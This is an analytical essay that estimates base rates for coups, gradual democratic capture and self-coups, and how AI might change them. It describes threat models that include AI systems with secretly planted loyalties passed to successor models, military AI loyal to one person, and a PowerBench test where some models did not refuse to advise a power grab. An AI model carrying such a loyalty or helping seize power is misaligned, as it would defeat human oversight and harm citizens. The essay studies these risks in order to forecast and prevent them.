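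The other 11 are electoral autocracies, a category that covers very different degrees of control. Nicaragua qualifies only because it still technically holds multiparty elections. President Daniel Ortega has shut down or silenced the opposition, and V-Dem ranks the country among the least democratic in the world. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party controls almost the whole legislature. It has replaced top judges, and it abolished presidential term limits in 2025. Georgia and Ivory Coast are harder to judge. Georgia's government has jailed several opposition leaders, and the Ivorian president's two main rivals were kept off the ballot in 2025.

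In the other seven countries, including Hungary, India and Mexico, opposition parties could still compete for power or constrain the government. This gives a rough estimate:

- Counting Nicaragua alone, an elected government has removed effective opposition in one of the 11 electoral autocracies (9%). Adding El Salvador, Georgia and Ivory Coast makes it four (36%).
- With the four closed autocracies included, the range is five to eight of the 15 breakdowns (33% to 53%).

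Elected leaders have caused about 0.7 to 1.3 breakdowns per 100 democracy-years since the Cold War. If the leaders in 9% to 36% of these breakdowns went on to remove effective opposition, the worldwide rate would be roughly 0.1% to 0.5% per democracy per year. This estimate rests on a judgment about very few countries, and the list leaves out declines that have already ended. Adding Turkey and Venezuela would raise the share, while adding countries that have since recovered would lower it.

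Russia is missing from the list because its decline has already ended, with the leader in control. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. When he reached the limit of two consecutive terms in 2008, he became prime minister and kept control from there. He returned to the presidency in 2012, and constitutional changes in 2020 allow him to stay until 2036. In the 2024 election, officials barred the main antiwar candidate and credited Putin with 87% of the vote, a month after his best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, died in prison. V-Dem still classes Russia as an electoral autocracy rather than a closed one, so the share of breakdowns that reach closed autocracy is a poor measure of how many leaders gain full control.

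Even closed autocracy can be temporary. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues found that in 67 of their 98 reversed declines, the country had become a closed autocracy before the reversal. Because this count includes only declines that were reversed, the chance of escaping closed autocracy could be much lower than 67 in 98. Many of the 67 were also brief military regimes or wartime occupations, which are weak evidence about an elected leader who spent years taking over the state.

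### How long leaders stay after a coup or after extending their own rule

*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) compared leaders whom coups put in power with leaders who used extra-constitutional means to stay beyond their legal term. Zhu calls staying on this way an "autocoup". The definition differs from that of a self-coup because it requires an extended term and includes legalistic maneuvers, such as Xi Jinping's removal of China's presidential term limits in 2018.

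Zhu found 83 attempts to extend a term between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. The success rate for coups is about 50%, which supports the idea that incumbents have an advantage. The gap may be exaggerated, since a president who quietly drops the idea of a third term may never be counted as a failure.

Zhu excluded leaders who lasted less than 180 days, and measured survival from the day a coup leader took power or the day a term-extender should have left office. Among the remaining leaders, coup leaders lasted 6.6 years on average and term-extenders 9.4 years. The next table uses Zhu's survival curves to give the share of leaders known to have stayed for at least a given time. The true shares could be higher, because some leaders were still in office when the data ended.

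| Time in power after the event | Leaders who extended their term (60) | Leaders installed by a coup (154) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 68% | 40% |
| 10 years | 32% | 21% |
| 20 years | 15% | 9% |
| 30 years | 3% | 2% |

The difference largely disappears in Zhu's preferred statistical model, which adjusts for regime type, the economy and political violence as they change over time. Term-extenders' estimated risk of being forced out was 1.22 times that of leaders who did neither, and coup leaders' was 1.26 times. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from 1. Regime type mattered far more. Leaders of military regimes faced about three times the risk of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

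Despite that result, one route may still be more secure than the other. Coups often create military regimes, so a model that holds regime type constant may remove part of the coup's own effect. Such a model compares leaders who run the same type of regime, but a forecaster usually doesn't know in advance which type a successful plotter would build. The simple averages may therefore be more useful for forecasting, although they also reflect differences between the countries where coups and term extensions happen.

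The finding also depends on the data and model used. A June 2024 draft, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024), reported that coup leaders were 2.42 times as likely to be ousted as term-extenders. It used an earlier version of the dataset and did not control for regime type in the same way. In the final model, only 20 of the 58 term-extenders were forced out, too few to rule out a sizable difference.

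Another limit, which matters more for elected leaders, is that Zhu's model counts only forced exits as removals. A leader who loses an election, as Orbán did, drops out of the data without being counted as removed. The sample also mixes democracies with autocracies and excludes leaders who weaken democracy without overstaying a term.

Zhu's results suggest a clearer difference in the level of democracy. A country's Polity score typically fell sharply after a coup but returned to its earlier level within two years, whereas after a term extension it fell and stayed down over the same period. Reversal rates that combine coups with gradual captures may therefore overstate how often gradual captures are reversed, though two years is a short time to judge by.

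None of the 214 leaders in Zhu's survival curves is known to have stayed in power for 50 years. Death limits personal rule, but a regime can outlast its founder, as North Korea's has through three generations of the Kim family since 1948. Its survival so far doesn't show that it is irreversible. There is therefore no historical base rate for irreversible rule, with or without AI.

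## Is gradual capture a better model than a coup for a leader equipped with AI?

For elected heads of government, gradual capture is a better starting point than a coup, because they already run the agencies that would buy and use the AI. It is a poor model for generals and the heads of AI companies, and a rate for democracies can't be used to estimate the risk in China. Even for elected leaders, it could mislead forecasters, because every leader in the historical data needed many other people to cooperate, and sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work.

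### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's report, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways that AI systems would raise the risk of a seizure of power if they surpassed top human experts and a company could run millions of copies of them.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, which the report calls singular loyalty. They could do this openly. For example, a president could argue that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief, and a crisis could leave little time to add safeguards.

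An AI system could also have a secret loyalty to someone other than the ministry or army it appears to serve, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems design their own successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on, so the executive could plant it long before any army buys the final product.

A few people could also gain exclusive access to the strongest AI, leaving their opponents with something much weaker. The hardware is already concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these three companies rent much of that capacity to others, so owning it does not by itself give them exclusive access to the strongest AI.

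Davidson thinks singular loyalty could be enough by itself for a seizure of power. In his interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, he was much less sure about exclusive access. The most obvious use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and the government.

The table matches the report's main paths to the closest historical model.

| Path | Who might take it | Closest model |
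| --- | --- | --- |
| Military AI obeys one person | Head of state or senior officer | Self-coup or coup |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Most likely a company executive | Coup, but from outside the state |
| Someone hacks military AI | Anyone with far better cyber tools than the defenders | Coup or self-coup, if the hacker is an official |
| Someone secretly builds an automated force | Head of state, officer or company executive | Coup or self-coup, if the builder is an official |
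| Officers use AI to make their coup look certain to succeed | Military officers | Coup |
| A leader uses AI to win elections, watch opponents and replace officials | Head of state | Gradual capture |

Most of these paths are sudden, but the number of paths is not evidence of how likely each one is. They can also be stages of a single process. In the report's example of an executive coup, a head of state takes control of AI development, wins landslide elections with AI's help, and prosecutes opponents selectively. In the last step, he uses a cyberattack he secretly ordered as a pretext to take emergency powers and dissolve the legislature. V-Dem's scores would probably have started falling well before that step, while Powell and Thyne's coup list would never include the case.

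### Why gradual capture fits an elected leader

On top of the usual advantages of office, a head of government can influence which AI systems the state buys and whose orders they follow. Opponents may have equally good AI, but Davidson pointed out to Filan that it could only analyze and recommend, since it would have no legal authority to act for the state.

AI would make it easier to harass opponents by legal means. Governments leave many of their powers partly unused because they lack the staff. The Indian tax officers who searched the BBC's offices in 2023 could hardly have examined the accounts of every critical journalist in the country. With enough AI labor, a government could audit them all, and each audit might be lawful.

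Officials can also obstruct a leader by delaying an order, interpreting it narrowly, refusing it or telling a journalist about it. AI systems that replaced them might do none of these things. Forethought is especially concerned about replacing officials in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

A leader could have surprisingly good legal cover for using AI to capture the armed forces. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If a government removes the operators, nobody checks whether an order is legal unless the AI does. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the clear intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text prohibits it.

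A company executive would have to keep an AI model's loyalty to them secret, and someone could discover it years later by running a better test on a stored copy. A president who publicly demands loyal AI avoids that risk and can defeat opponents one at a time.

These arguments show that elected leaders would have the opportunity, but not how many would take it. The historical rate is useful because it reflects how often leaders with the powers of office have ended democracy.

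### Power could concentrate while elections continue

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025 for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that AI could concentrate power without a coup or any other obvious end to democracy. In the future United States she described, elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI that favors the technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the best government payments. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

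The argument depends on people losing their economic leverage. Workers can strike, and governments need their taxes. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, governments have less reason to care what citizens want.

Hadshar compares this to oil wealth, which can free a government from depending on its people. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a democracy. As she acknowledges, this could also be because Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. AI could eventually provide a larger share of revenue than oil does in any of these countries, and there would be little historical evidence for such a case.

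Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can vote, so political rights don't depend only on economic value. Hadshar agreed and does not expect Americans to lose the vote, but she expects voting to matter less.

Her argument supports a gradual model, but not the use of V-Dem's breakdown rate. The people who gain power in her example are mostly outside the government, so the EDI could stay fairly high while elected officials lost control of the important decisions. This shift might not appear in either the coup list or the episodes data. A forecaster who wants to include this outcome would first have to define it, perhaps by asking whether an elected government could still overrule the largest AI companies.

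Davidson and Hadshar both take deliberate power grabs seriously, but Hadshar gives more weight to wealth and to whether people can understand what is going on. Even so, she told Qureshi that power concentration is more worrying when someone is deliberately pursuing it, and that someone probably will be. If so, what presidents and company leaders try to do matters a great deal.

### Automated forces could make sudden seizures easier

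The coup model becomes more relevant if governments automate their armies. Coup plotters today have to convince soldiers that the coup will succeed, an idea Davidson takes from *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups. *Seizing Power* argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. A small force can therefore sometimes take over a country while a much larger army stands aside.

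*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) includes this problem in a statistical model of coups. In a global game, each person has imperfect information about the regime's strength and decides whether to join a coup partly by guessing what others will do. The model separates the rewards of a successful coup from the regime's strength and from the quality of potential participants' information.

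Machines that simply follow orders would not have to guess what the others will do. A rate based on past coups could therefore be much too low for an automated army, even if the rewards of a coup stay the same. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of the AI forces were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during the crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyberattack, unlike other attacks, can let the attacker take control of the other side's weapons, not just disable them.

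Elected leaders could use automated forces too. In South Korea in 2024, lawmakers were able to vote down martial law partly because soldiers were reluctant to use force against them. A president with obedient automated forces might not have faced that reluctance. Such a seizure would be sudden, but it would be a self-coup, so the coup count would not be the right base rate for it.

Qureshi objected that armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar replied that the United States built the atomic bomb within about five years when it feared that Germany would get there first. She also worries that a slow army will get little practice at vetting AI and then adopt it in a rush. Her example shows that an army can move fast under pressure, but not how likely that is with AI. Slow procurement is still a good reason to give a coup that relies on military AI less weight in the next few years than later.

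### What happens if leaders need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and argues that AI could weaken this dependence. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone organizing a project that large has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable.

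An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a leader's plan depends on ten officials, any one of whom can stop it by refusing. Each has an 80% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten cooperate is

0.8^10 = 11%

If AI replaces seven of them and always obeys, the chance becomes

0.8^3 = 51%

The plan is almost five times as likely to go ahead, even though the leader is no more ambitious than before. Real officials influence one another, and leaders can often dismiss those who refuse. In Turkey and Venezuela, resistance inside the state delayed leaders but did not stop them. For such leaders, AI might do more to speed up a takeover than to make it possible.

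AI also can't replace everyone whose cooperation a leader needs. It could do the work of a soldier or a tax inspector, but a legislator's vote counts because the law gives it to that person. Even with excellent AI, Orbán would have needed his two-thirds majority to pass Hungary's constitution. A leader could ignore the legislature, but that would turn gradual capture into an open power grab, whose success depends on who controls the armed forces.

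The seven or eight years between the onset of autocratization and democratic breakdown in Hungary, Turkey and India are an uncertain guide to how long an AI-enabled takeover would take. AI could help a leader find loyal staff, draft laws and build cases against opponents faster, but it would not bring forward the next election or the end of a judge's term.

Past recoveries may also be a poor guide to whether an AI-enabled seizure of power could be reversed. At least half of the democratic breakdowns since 1994 were later reversed, but the leaders behind them still needed workers, soldiers and election officials. Davidson gives the example of military rulers in Ghana who handed power back after discontent spread through a society they could not run alone. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI did all the economic and military work. She adds that a government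 run by AI could preserve a dictator's goals after the dictator dies.

An automated army that obeys the president would remove the need for human soldiers' cooperation, and it would also protect the president from disloyal generals. *Gradual Disempowerment* counts the threat of a coup among the restraints on autocrats, so a leader with such an army could become both safer in office and freer to abuse power. Coups by officers could therefore become rarer while takeovers by leaders become more common. Multiplying both historical rates by the same factor to account for AI would miss this difference.

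### What governments have done with AI so far

Governments have used AI to watch people and to decide whom to investigate or target, but none is known to have replaced so many soldiers or officials with AI that a refusal to follow orders would no longer matter.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six such systems:

- Flock Safety's license plate readers in the United States
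- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam tested for screening welfare applications
- Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to select targets in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Chinese police use in Xinjiang to flag people for investigation
- Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro that police have used to detain people on their way to protests

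They found the features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ significantly between the two. The features include the use of administrative data for law enforcement or political punishment, and gaps in regulation that leave little to deter misuse. Security and military agencies often ran centralized systems without formal oversight. Where several organizations shared a system, it was harder to hold any of them responsible.

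The most important finding for a forecast is that human oversight sometimes failed because the people using the systems did not follow the rules. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends provides little check on it. A leader could therefore gain some of the benefits of automation well before AI can replace the people who use it.

The study can't show how common these problems are, because Sania and colleagues picked six systems with enough public information in English. It also doesn't measure whether any leader gained power as a result. One of the six is partly a case of restraint, since Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after a pilot produced biased results.

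All six systems resemble the tools of gradual capture more than those of a coup. They help people who already hold authority find and monitor others, and none gives one person command of an automated army.

The United States shows that a leader can weaken human checks without AI. Trump didn't need software to replace the inspectors general he dismissed, because their job was to constrain the executive. Soldiers are harder to do without, and Davidson told Filan that Trump had run into friction with the military when he wanted its help against protests. Davidson regards American soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution as a strong barrier that automation could remove.

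### What could make a takeover harder

Opponents can use AI too. Forethought recommends sharing AI that is good at strategy as widely as possible, and giving powerful cyber tools first to the people who protect critical systems. Davidson suggested that armies could use AI from two companies. One company's system would control a robot and the other's could shut it down, so someone who corrupted only one of the systems could not rely on the robot.

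In an early case of sharing, in spring 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It first gave access to a limited group, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their defenses. This is close to what Forethought recommends for cyber tools, but it also meant that one private company decided who could prepare.

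Hadshar told Qureshi that AI tools could help ordinary people coordinate quickly enough to defend their interests, though the same tools could help plotters. Another protection, auditing AI for secret loyalties, would make it harder for a company to take over a government, but it might stop the company from disabling its AI if the government abused it.

AI systems could refuse to help. In one test request from *PowerBench* (2026), the head of a national records commission wants to take over a citizens' assembly's power to settle disputed public facts. Of 24 models, 18 refuse to advise on this. One request can't show how the models behave in general, and a government that can choose its supplier needs only one of the six that didn't refuse.

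That request is also more typical of gradual capture than of a coup, because the official plans to gain the power through a reform of the commission's charter. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) puts test requests about military coups and democratic erosion in separate categories. The distinction is useful because a model that refuses to help plan a coup might still draft a law that packs a court.

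Forethought's proposal that AI should follow the law would also do more to prevent a coup than a gradual capture, because a leader with enough votes can change the law first. Nearly all of Orbán's early changes would have passed a simple test of legality. Forethought also proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests. That rule would cover such cases better, but partisan interest is much harder to define than legality. A new election law, for example, can both correct a real problem and help the governing party.

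Wide access to AI and AI systems that refuse to help seize power could lower the risk below its historical rate if both are in place before governments automate much of their work. The order matters because a leader who already controls the state could remove some of these protections.

### Which model fits which actor

The table gives a starting model for each kind of actor and the main reason that AI could make it misleading.

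| Actor | Starting model | Why the old rate could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elected head of government | Gradual capture, with a self-coup as a possible last step | AI could replace people whose refusal slowed earlier leaders |
| Military officers in a democracy | Coups against democracies | Plotters may need fewer soldiers, but the leader may have loyal AI too |
| Head of an AI company | No good historical model | Past companies did not control a technology that could replace soldiers |
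| Ruler of an autocracy | Earlier attempts by autocrats to extend or tighten their rule | AI could replace the officials and soldiers who can still restrain the ruler |

The head of an AI company who tried to seize power would have few precedents. Davidson mentioned the role of American fruit companies in coups in poor countries, but he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to take over a state. Soldiers have to operate the weapons, and armies buy from several suppliers. AI could change both, but the company's leader would still have to gain control of hundreds of different military systems without anyone noticing, which Davidson thinks may be too difficult. With so few precedents, a forecast that includes company takeovers needs a separate estimate for them, based mostly on judgment. If the executive instead helps a president stay in power, the case counts as a takeover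 by an incumbent.

China needs a separate estimate too, because it has no democracy to break down. Davidson sees a high risk that the leaders of China and Russia will use AI to cement their rule, since they have already removed many of the checks on their power. V-Dem's episodes would be a poor way to measure this risk, because a score already close to zero has little room to fall. Zhu's data on leaders who overstayed their terms, including Xi Jinping, are a closer match. They measure how often such attempts succeed, but not how likely a ruler is to make one in a given year.

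*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous AI can only imitate loyalty and because automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. Unrest is less of a danger if AI can also suppress it, but the ruler then relies even more on the AI's obedience. A ruler who misjudges that obedience could lose power to the AI itself, and neither coups nor autocratization episodes provide a base rate for that outcome.

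## How far does the choice of data change a ten-year estimate?

Counting democratic breakdowns instead of coups raises an average democracy's estimated ten-year risk from about 6% to 14%. Adjusting for a democracy's wealth and age makes a much bigger difference, and can cut the 14% to less than 1%. The assumed effect of AI matters about as much as wealth and age, but historical data can't show how large that effect will be.

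### From a yearly rate to a seizure of power

To estimate the risk for one democracy, a forecaster needs three inputs: a yearly rate *h*, the share *s* of those events serious enough to count as a seizure of power, and a multiplier *m* for the effect of AI. The ten-year risk is then

1 − (1 − *h* × *s* × *m*)^10

The main candidates for *h* are the rate of successful coups against democracies (0.6% a year), the breakdown rate for all democracies (1.5%) and Treisman's V-Dem estimate for a rich, old democracy like the United States (0.07%). Adjusting the last figure for the 2025 fall in the American score raises it to 0.26%.

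The calculation includes the share *s* because many of these events fall well short of a full seizure. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful after only seven days, whereas a seizure in this estimate means that no party, court or election can block or remove the ruler. Between 9% and 36% of recent breakdowns under elected governments have met that definition, or 33% to 53% if breakdowns from coups and civil war are included. The calculation uses one third because it falls within both ranges.

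For an average democracy without any effect from AI, the yearly risk of a seizure is 1.5% × 1/3 = 0.5%, and the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.995^10 = 4.9%. The table repeats the calculation for each starting rate.

| Starting rate | Yearly rate | Ten-year chance of the event | Ten-year chance of a seizure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful coup, average democracy | 0.6% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Breakdown, average democracy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 4.9% |
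| Breakdown, rich, old democracy | 0.07% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Breakdown, United States after 2025 | 0.26% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

(The 4.9% is slightly more than a third of 14.0% because the formula keeps a country at risk after a milder breakdown. That is reasonable, since a leader who has tilted elections can go on to crush the opposition.)

Counting breakdowns instead of coups multiplies the ten-year estimate by 2.4. The estimate for a rich, old democracy is one-twentieth of that for an average democracy, or about one-fifth for the United States after 2025. Treisman's older estimate of 1 in 3,000 a year implies a ten-year breakdown risk of 0.3%.

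For a rich, old democracy, counting coups instead of breakdowns makes little difference in absolute terms. A coup that ended its democracy would also count as a breakdown, so on Treisman's estimate the two figures can differ by at most 0.7 percentage points.

The coup rate must also exclude coups against autocracies. Including them raises the rate to about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years, based on the counts in *Coups and regimes*.

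### What AI does to the estimate

All the multipliers in the next table are judgments. AI might halve the risk if it is widely available and the systems refuse to help with power grabs. Tom Davidson's forecast implies a multiplier close to five. A multiplier of ten assumes that governments have automated much of their armed forces without good safeguards.

| Starting rate | AI halves the risk | AI has no effect | 5 times the risk | 10 times the risk |
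| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful coup, average democracy | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18% |
| Breakdown, average democracy | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 40% |
| Breakdown, rich, old democracy | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Breakdown, United States after 2025 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The results run from 0.1% to 40%, and the inputs contribute very unequally to that spread.

| Input | Range | Effect on the yearly risk |
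| --- | --- | --- |
| Coups or breakdowns | 0.6% to 1.5% | 2.5 times |
| Share of breakdowns that count as a seizure | 9% to 53% | 6 times |
| Effect of AI | 0.5 to 10 | 20 times |
| Wealth and age | 0.07% to 1.5% | 21 times |

The choice of dataset affects the ten-year estimate less than any other input. The width of the range for AI depends entirely on the spread of the multipliers in the table, and if a forecaster considered a hundredfold increase possible, AI would be by far the largest input.

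Forecasters usually know whether their country is rich and old, and this should remove most of the uncertainty in the last row. Much of it remains for the United States because nobody knows how much wealth and age still protect a democracy that has already started to decline. The 0.26% is best read as a minimum, and someone who thinks the decline has removed most of that protection could defend using the average democracy's 1.5%.

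The effect of AI may also depend on the country. If soldiers' refusal to break the law is what protects old democracies, automation would remove more protection from them than from countries where soldiers already obey illegal orders. A rich, old democracy's rate would have to be multiplied by 21 to reach the average, so even the figures in the last column of the table could be too low for such a country.

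Economic growth from AI could instead lower the risk of democratic breakdown. In Treisman's Polity model, five extra percentage points of growth would cut that risk by about a third. But the model is based on economies that depended on human workers, and growth that made most workers unnecessary might not protect democracy in the same way.

The formula also holds AI's effect constant from year to year. If AI instead had no effect for five years and then multiplied the annual risk by ten, the ten-year risk for the United States would be 4.7%, compared with 8.3% if the tenfold increase applied from the start.

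Davidson expects the risk to be spread even more unevenly over time. In an interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, published as Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he said the danger would probably appear and be resolved within about four years, possibly without an election in between. He thinks the risk could then almost disappear if governments and companies have deployed AI that maintains the balance of power. If he is right, a ten-year estimate depends heavily on whether those four years fall inside the decade, which we can't infer from past coups and breakdowns.

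### Three errors to avoid

Adding the coup rate to the breakdown rate gives a ten-year risk of 19%, but this double-counts coups that end a democracy. Counting each event once gives 14% to 17%.

Routes to an AI-enabled seizure can overlap too. Davidson suggested on AXRP that his estimate should perhaps be higher, because either a company or a head of state could seize power and the two risks might add up. A forecaster can add them if their definitions don't overlap. For example, a company executive who helps a president stay in power should count only once.

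Treating the start of a democratic decline as a seizure of power inflates the ten-year estimate. About 2.7% of stable democracies start to decline each year, which gives a 24% chance over ten years. The estimated chance of a seizure in an average democracy, without any effect from AI, is about a fifth of that. For the United States, the same mistake would give a probability of 100%, because its decline has already started.

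*Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), an online collection of forecasts, shows how easily these outcomes get confused. It originally said that 70% of backsliding cases end in full autocracy. It later changed this to about 30% ending in stable authoritarian regimes, citing a V-Dem finding that 73% of recent episodes were reversed. But the new figure doesn't follow from that finding, because some unreversed episodes stop while the country is still a democracy, and others began in autocracies.

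The 1.5% breakdown rate comes from 1993 to 2019, when AI played almost no part in politics. AI adds only the risk above the rate without AI. With a multiplier of five, the total ten-year risk of a seizure in the United States is 4.2%, of which 0.9 percentage points would exist anyway and 3.4 come from AI (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

When the risks are small, the share that AI adds is roughly

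(*m* − 1) / *m*

The share of power seizures attributable to AI is 80% for a multiplier of five and 50% for a multiplier of two. For a multiplier of one it is zero, even if every leader who seizes power uses AI to do it. If a president uses AI to draft a law that party lawyers would have drafted just as well, the power grab is AI-enabled, but AI hasn't made it more likely.

### Published forecasts

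Very few people have published a probability of an AI-enabled seizure of power, and Davidson's is the clearest. He told Docker he would guess 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years, and around 2% from existing political trends if AI were ignored. This implies AI adds about eight percentage points, although it isn't entirely clear whether he meant the 10% to include power grabs that would happen without AI.

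On AXRP, Davidson also gave 10% for the United States, without a time limit or a historical reference class, and called the number "very made up". It was about the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself. He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that anyone would attempt something as extreme as a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He gave two such steps about 40% each, which multiplies to 16%, and described the result as roughly 10%.

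Hadshar gives no number, only the judgment that the probability of extreme power concentration is high enough to be very concerning. She does cite a Metaculus forecast of something that would make one route easier, a 30% chance that a G20 country fields a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. (Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions.)

Other forecasts of democratic breakdown vary enormously. In 2020 the political scientist Adam Przeworski used the 22 earlier transfers of power between American parties to estimate a 1 in 1.8 million chance that either side in an American election would not respect the result. Donald Trump lost that November's election and refused to accept the result, though he left office.

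Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* criticized Przeworski's estimate as far too precise. It counted 1,076 country-years without a breakdown among democracies more than 50 years old. If every year counts as a separate observation, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk runs from zero to 0.34%. But years are not really independent, since the same president usually governs for at least four of them and a recession can hit many countries at once. At the other extreme, treating each of the 25 older democracies as a single observation gives an estimate of 3.7%. The post admitted there was no good way to choose within that wide range and settled on 0.2% to 1% a year, or 2% to 10% over ten years.

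Metaculus forecasters were much more worried in October 2025. *Prediction markets & many experts* reports that they gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3% chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, put the chance that Trump's second term would be "the end of Democracy as we know it" at 48%. These numbers are hard to compare because each question defines a different event, and the last one depends heavily on its writer's judgment.

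Manifold also showed a 61% chance that V-Dem would still class the United States as a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term. Five months later, Nord and colleagues reported that the country had already lost that status but was still an electoral democracy. A market on liberal-democracy status is therefore a poor forecast of democratic breakdown, let alone of a seizure of power.

Prices for unlikely events can also stay too high in long-running markets, as commenters on the collection pointed out. If an event trades at 5% and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%, betting against it means tying up 95 cents for years to gain five, and few traders will do that. This problem doesn't explain the 25% on Metaculus, where nobody stakes money.

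Metaculus also publishes an index of threats to American democracy. *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) describes a version that averaged the probabilities of 39 events and used answers for 2021 to 2024 as base rates. A later version has 153 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. Such an average can show whether forecasters are becoming more worried, but it isn't the probability of a breakdown. Four years in one country are also a very small reference class, and they contain no breakdown.

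Another question, Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020), comes with a related forecast of a 50% chance that the US drops below 7 out of 10 on the Economist's index by 2040. The index still classes a country scoring just below 7 as a flawed democracy.

Forecasts based on coups usually look only a year ahead. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (2017) ranked 161 countries using models of irregular leadership changes. Such models can help identify the countries most at risk next year, but they leave out gradual capture.

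The next table converts the main forecasts into constant yearly rates so that they are easier to compare.

| Forecast | Event | Yearly rate | Reference class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, with AI | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 0.35% | None |
| Davidson, without AI | Coup in the United States from existing political trends | 0.07% | None |
| Treisman for Good Authority | Breakdown in the United States | 0.03% | Past democracies, adjusted for income, growth and political history |
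| Skeptonomics | Breakdown in an old democracy | 0.2% to 1% | Democracies over 50 years old |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | United States no longer a democracy by 2030 | 5% to 7% | Left to each forecaster |

The Metaculus figure is more than 150 times Treisman's. Part of the difference is timing, because Treisman's estimate was for 2016 and the Metaculus forecasters had seen most of 2025. They were also judging a particular president, while Treisman's model treats the United States as one rich, old democracy among others.

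Davidson's guesses are close to the historical method's estimates for the United States after 2025. Over 30 years, the method gives a 2.6% chance of a seizure without AI and 12% with a multiplier of five, compared with his 2% and 10%. Only the match between the two figures without AI counts as evidence, because the multiplier of five came from his forecast.
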